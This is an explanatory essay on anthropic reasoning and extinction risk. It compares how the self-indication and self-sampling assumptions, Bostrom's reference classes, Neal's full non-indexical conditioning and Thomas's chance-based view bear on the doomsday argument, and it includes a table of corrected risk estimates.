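Monton is defending SIA, so he can agree with Neal. SIA multiplies the credence of each history in the table by its total population. That restores all four to 0.25, which removes the shifts towards a short past and a short future. The Ussherian conclusion is therefore a problem for people who accept SSA without SIA, and if it is absurd, they have a reason to adopt SIA.

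## What the dispute means for estimates of extinction risk

If SIA survives Bostrom's objection, you can keep your ordinary estimate of the risk of extinction. If SIA fails and nothing else blocks the doomsday argument, you have to raise that estimate, probably by a lot. The doomsday argument can only adjust an estimate you already have.

### The size of the correction

The correction multiplies the odds of H1 by the ratio of the larger total to the smaller. That ratio is 1,000 for H1 and H2, but it would be 10 for someone who expects only 2 trillion people in the long run.

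| Credence in the smaller total | Corrected, if the larger total is 1,000 times the smaller | Corrected, if it is ten times the smaller | With SIA, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 34% | 5% |
| 1% | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |

Reducing the ordinary risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent cuts the odds of H1 by a factor of about five, both before and after the correction, even though the corrected risk only drops from 98 per cent to 91. The correction also applies equally to every cause of an early end, so it gives no reason to worry more about asteroids than about wars.

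The more people you think might live in the long run, the larger the correction. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* mentions a future in which humans settle 10¹⁰ stars with 10¹⁰ people around each. That makes at least 10²⁰ people, a billion times as many as if humanity stopped at 10¹¹. Someone who initially gave the smaller total a one-in-a-million chance would end up 99.9 per cent sure of it. Neal also points out that the correction depends on archaeology. If an extra 100 billion people had lived in ancient China, the smaller total might go up from 100 billion to 200 billion, halving the correction. He doubts that such a discovery should affect anyone's views about colonising the galaxy.

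None of this gives a date for extinction. H1 is an early end only by comparison with H2, since it leaves 140 billion people still to be born, which would take more than a thousand years at roughly today's rate of 130 million births a year.

The calculation also needs a definite starting figure, which many people don't have. Benétreau-Dupin (2018), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, proposes representing ignorance by a set of priors instead of a single one, mainly to deal with Gott's version of the argument. Someone using the table who would accept any starting figure between 0.1 and 5 per cent can conclude only that the corrected risk is between 50 and 98 per cent.

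Leslie brought the argument into the study of extinction with *The End of the World* (1996), a book on its science and ethics, and concluded that people have regularly underestimated the danger. In 2001, Bostrom likewise introduced the argument as purporting to show that the risk has been systematically underestimated. Mark Greenberg, who reviewed Leslie's book critically in the London Review of Books, noted that the argument would yield the same conclusion at any point in human history.

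Greenberg mainly objects that Leslie treats us as typical humans without saying how anyone could have sampled us. If you pick a random square foot of England and find the nearest person, you will probably get someone in the countryside, although most English people live in towns. Similarly, if you pick a random moment in history and then someone alive at that moment, you are more likely to get a person from a thinly populated age than if you had picked from a list of all births. The figures in the table assume a random pick from the list of births.

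### Rejecting both the correction and SIA

Bostrom rejects SIA but doesn't accept the correction either. He and Ćirković call the doomsday argument "inconclusive" and say one can consistently reject both it and SIA. They argue that SSA uses information about which observer you are but ignores what you know about which moment of your life this is. Under Bostrom's fuller theory, you therefore reason as if you were a random sample from observer-moments, which are short stretches of an observer's life. The reference class can change from one moment to the next, depending partly on what you know at the time.

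This could remove the correction if, for example, your class leaves out anyone who already knows that humanity has outlasted its first 200 billion members. The class might then be about the same size on H1 and H2, so your membership in it would favour neither hypothesis, and the probability of H1 would stay at 5 per cent. If the class were twice as large on H2, that probability would rise to about 10 per cent. Bostrom and Ćirković think you are free to reject the assumptions that lead to 98 per cent, and arguably ought to, because those assumptions have such counterintuitive consequences.

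A forum post, *The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, half-jokingly suggests a similar restriction. Once people know a lot more about the world, they will rarely wonder why they live so early, so those who do wonder should expect to be early.

This position also lets Bostrom answer Monton's argument. The probability that you are the person with property k depends on the reference class too. If the class is suitably narrow, that probability is the same on H1 and H2, so there is no doomsday shift for SIA to cancel. Bostrom can then reject SIA without favouring small populations as presumptuously as the philosopher favours large ones.

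It is difficult to decide who belongs in the reference class. Bostrom compares the choice to choosing a prior, but Neal answers that a prior reflects beliefs about the world, whereas a reference class reflects an ethical judgement, if it reflects anything. If our descendants will colonise the galaxy only after putting computers in their brains, and such people don't count, the doomsday argument no longer makes colonisation less likely. Neal also asks why the unit should be a person at all. It could be an intellectual community. There were many of these in the past, there is one now, and there would be many again if civilisation collapsed. A civilisation that colonised the galaxy would probably stay in touch and remain a single community, so counting communities makes colonisation *more* likely than we thought. It's hard to see why a forecast of extinction should depend on choices like these.

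### Returning to the ordinary estimate

Monton's paper seems to have had little influence beyond its direct critics. Neal doesn't cite it, although his example of people born between the invention of nuclear weapons and the first moon landing makes almost the same point. Bradley (2012), in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, refers readers to his own 2005 reply to Monton but not to Monton's paper. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, and Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, don't mention the paper either. All four works still bear on Monton's claim.

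Neal's own method, full non-indexical conditioning, needs neither SSA nor SIA. You condition on everything you know, including all your memories, except the indexical fact that you are the person who has them. In effect, you ask how likely it is under each hypothesis that *someone* has those memories.

Neal illustrates this with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely. You are one of them, and you toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. Twenty subjects should now seem 20 times as likely as one, because you were 20 times as likely to be recruited. If you condition only on the fact that some subject got that sequence, the ratio is about 7, which is wrong. But you also know that this subject has your hair colour, went to your school and shares your opinion of rice pudding. Any one subject is so unlikely to match all these details that a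 match is almost exactly 20 times as likely with 20 subjects as with one. Conditioning on the details therefore gives the right ratio without any mention of "I".

Neal's method leaves the risk at 5 per cent when applied to H1 and H2, because the two hypotheses describe the same past and so make it equally likely that someone with your memories exists. In Monton's terms, Neal conditions on a very detailed version of K, the proposition that someone has property k, but not on M, the proposition that you are that person. There is therefore no shift for SIA to cancel.

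Neal's method still favours theories with more observers, so he also has to deal with the presumptuous philosopher. He thinks the philosopher is right to prefer the denser theory when two theories differ in how densely observers are spread, as T3 and T4 do. When they differ in the size of the universe, he thinks no clear conclusion follows. He also assumes that nobody else has exactly your memories. A duplicate is unlikely in the part of the universe we can see, which has perhaps 10⁴² observers, because even one bit per brain cell allows about 10 to the power 30 billion possible sets of memories. But in an infinite universe someone would have your memories whichever hypothesis was true, and Neal admits his method would need extending.

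Thomas derives the 5 per cent figure from the Principal Principle, David Lewis's rule that your credence in an event should usually match its objective chance if you know it. Thomas argues that this rule applies once your evidence picks out exactly one person and time in each possible world. In his example, there is an even chance that 100 billion or 100 quadrillion people will ever live, and you know that you are the 70 billionth. Doomsday reasoning would multiply the odds of the smaller total by a million, but Thomas says that your credence in each total should be one half after you learn your rank. If you had known nothing about your position, you should therefore have favoured the larger total by a million to one.

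SIA gives large populations this same advantage, and Thomas derives it from his rule instead of assuming it. He also derives a version of SSA, under which you should give equal credence to each position you might occupy in a given world. Odds of a million to one sound absurdly confident, but Thomas replies that having no idea who or when you are is itself absurd.

Thomas adds in a footnote that your evidence can identify you uniquely even if you have little idea of your birth rank, which supports Monton. Once you know that someone has property k, learning that you are that person locates you exactly, so your credence in H1 should equal its chance. Monton's answer to the presumptuous philosopher still may not work, because it isn't clear that a theory of everything has an objective chance of being true. Thomas suggests, though, that when we call two theories equally plausible, we may already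 be taking our own position for granted. If the physicists are doing this when they give T1 and T2 even odds, those odds already reflect SIA.

Thomas accepts what his view implies about duplicates, though it is the implication he is least satisfied with. Suppose the longer future consists of a million copies of the shorter one, far apart in space. You couldn't tell which copy you were in, however much you learned about your surroundings, so on his view you should remain extremely confident of the longer future.

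### Bradley and Adelstein

Bradley still defends the doomsday argument. In his simplest version, there is either one person or two, and learning that you are the first favours the hypothesis that there is only one. Bradley needs to assume only that you had some chance of being the second person if there were two.

That assumption is hard to reject, but it doesn't determine the size of the correction. Suppose you think that if H2 is true, you had only a 1 per cent chance of coming after the first 200 billion people. Learning that you are among the first 200 billion then raises your credence in H1 from 5 per cent to 5.05 per cent. To raise it to 98 per cent, you have to assume that if H2 is true, you were equally likely to be any of the 200 trillion people.

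Bradley rejects SIA because it would make your existence overwhelming evidence for the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics. According to Everett, the universe divides when someone makes a measurement, and each possible outcome occurs on some branch. There would then be vastly more observers than if only one outcome occurred, and SIA favors hypotheses with more observers. Bradley regards this inference as a real-life version of the presumptuous philosopher.

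Monton's reply doesn't seem to help here. Suppose a measurement has two equally likely outcomes, up and down, and you see up. It was certain that someone would see up on the Everett interpretation, but the chance was only one half on the other interpretation, so this favours Everett by 2 to 1. Given that someone sees up, the probability that you do is one half on Everett and 1 on the other. This returns the odds to where they started, so nothing offsets SIA.

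Adelstein takes the opposite side on both questions. In one example, a nuclear device will destroy the world only if a random number generator picks 47 from the numbers 1 to 50, a 2 per cent chance, and the world faces few other threats. If destruction would mean H1 and survival would mean H2, doomsday reasoning makes you 95 per cent confident that the number will be 47. Adelstein finds this absurd. The case is harder for the doomsday argument than ordinary risks are, because Leslie could say that we have underestimated the danger from asteroids, but here we know the chance exactly.

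Bostrom had defended a similar verdict in 2001. In his story, Adam and Eve resolve that unless a wounded deer limps past their cave, they will have a child, which would lead to billions of descendants. Bostrom held that Adam may then reasonably expect the deer, and that probabilistic reasoning sometimes misleads people in unusual circumstances. Adelstein replies that the objection is that Adam shouldn't have been confident in the first place, not that he would be misled.

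Adelstein argues that only SIA avoids such results, because without its initial preference for larger populations, nothing offsets the evidence that being early gives for a smaller one. He says that restricting the reference class to people alive so far doesn't help, because you can imagine an Adam who doesn't yet know that he is the first human and, for all he knows, could be anyone. Neal and Thomas avoid the 95 per cent figure without assuming SIA, but they too favour larger populations before anyone's position is known. It is therefore more plausible that avoiding such results requires this initial preference than that it requires SIA as a separate principle.

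Unlike Monton, Adelstein thinks the presumptuous philosopher reasons correctly. He imagines an enormous number of eggs. On one hypothesis they all hatch into people, and on the other only a few million do. He argues that if you hatched, you should favour the first. This argument, like Olum's comparison with selection from a pool, is unlikely to persuade opponents of SIA.

His other two replies don't depend on the eggs. First, nobody should be certain of SIA. Someone who is 90 per cent confident of SIA, and would otherwise be undecided between T1 and T2, ends up about 95 per cent confident of T2 and still has a reason to run the experiment. Second, people who reject SIA can be just as presumptuous. If archaeologists found that quadrillions of prehistoric humans had lived, someone who accepted SSA without SIA would have to distrust the finding, because being born so late would be surprising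 if it were true.

### If there are other civilisations

SIA keeps the risk at 5 per cent when only the number of humans is in question. Gerig (2012), in *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, accepts this but argues that the danger returns if there are many civilisations. In his thought experiment, God fills numbered rooms with people one at a time. If the Devil exists, he stops this after ten rooms; otherwise it continues to a million. You are in room 7. With a single civilisation, your existence favours the million rooms by 100,000 to 1, and being in room 7 favours the ten rooms by the same factor, so the two cancel. Now suppose there are so many civilisations that every possible person almost certainly exists somewhere, and that the Devil visits all of them or none. You would almost certainly exist either way, so your existence favours neither hypothesis, but being in room 7 still favours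 small civilisations by 100,000 to 1.

Neal holds that SIA also cancels this version of the argument. The disagreement is over how SIA works. Gerig imagines God drawing people from a finite pool, and your chance of being drawn cannot exceed 1. On the usual formula, which Monton's argument uses and Bostrom and Ćirković also give, a hypothesis gains in proportion to its number of observers, without limit. Civilisations of a million then gain 100,000 times as much as civilisations of ten, and the cancellation is exact. Thomas gives a reason to distrust the pool. Even if God did choose people at random, it might be certain for you in advance that you exist.

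SIA can also raise the estimated risk by itself. Adelstein discusses Katja Grace's 2010 argument about why we see no aliens. Something must prevent most planets from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. It could act early, by making life rare, or late, by destroying civilisations at about our stage. If it acts late, there are more observers like us, so SIA favours the explanation that is worse for our future. Adelstein accepts this but doubts that it allows a confident prediction of doom, partly because SIA also favours an infinite population, which would be the same size whether the obstacle comes early or late. Under Neal's method, the absence of visible aliens also leads to some pessimism about our prospects, though less than the doomsday argument does.
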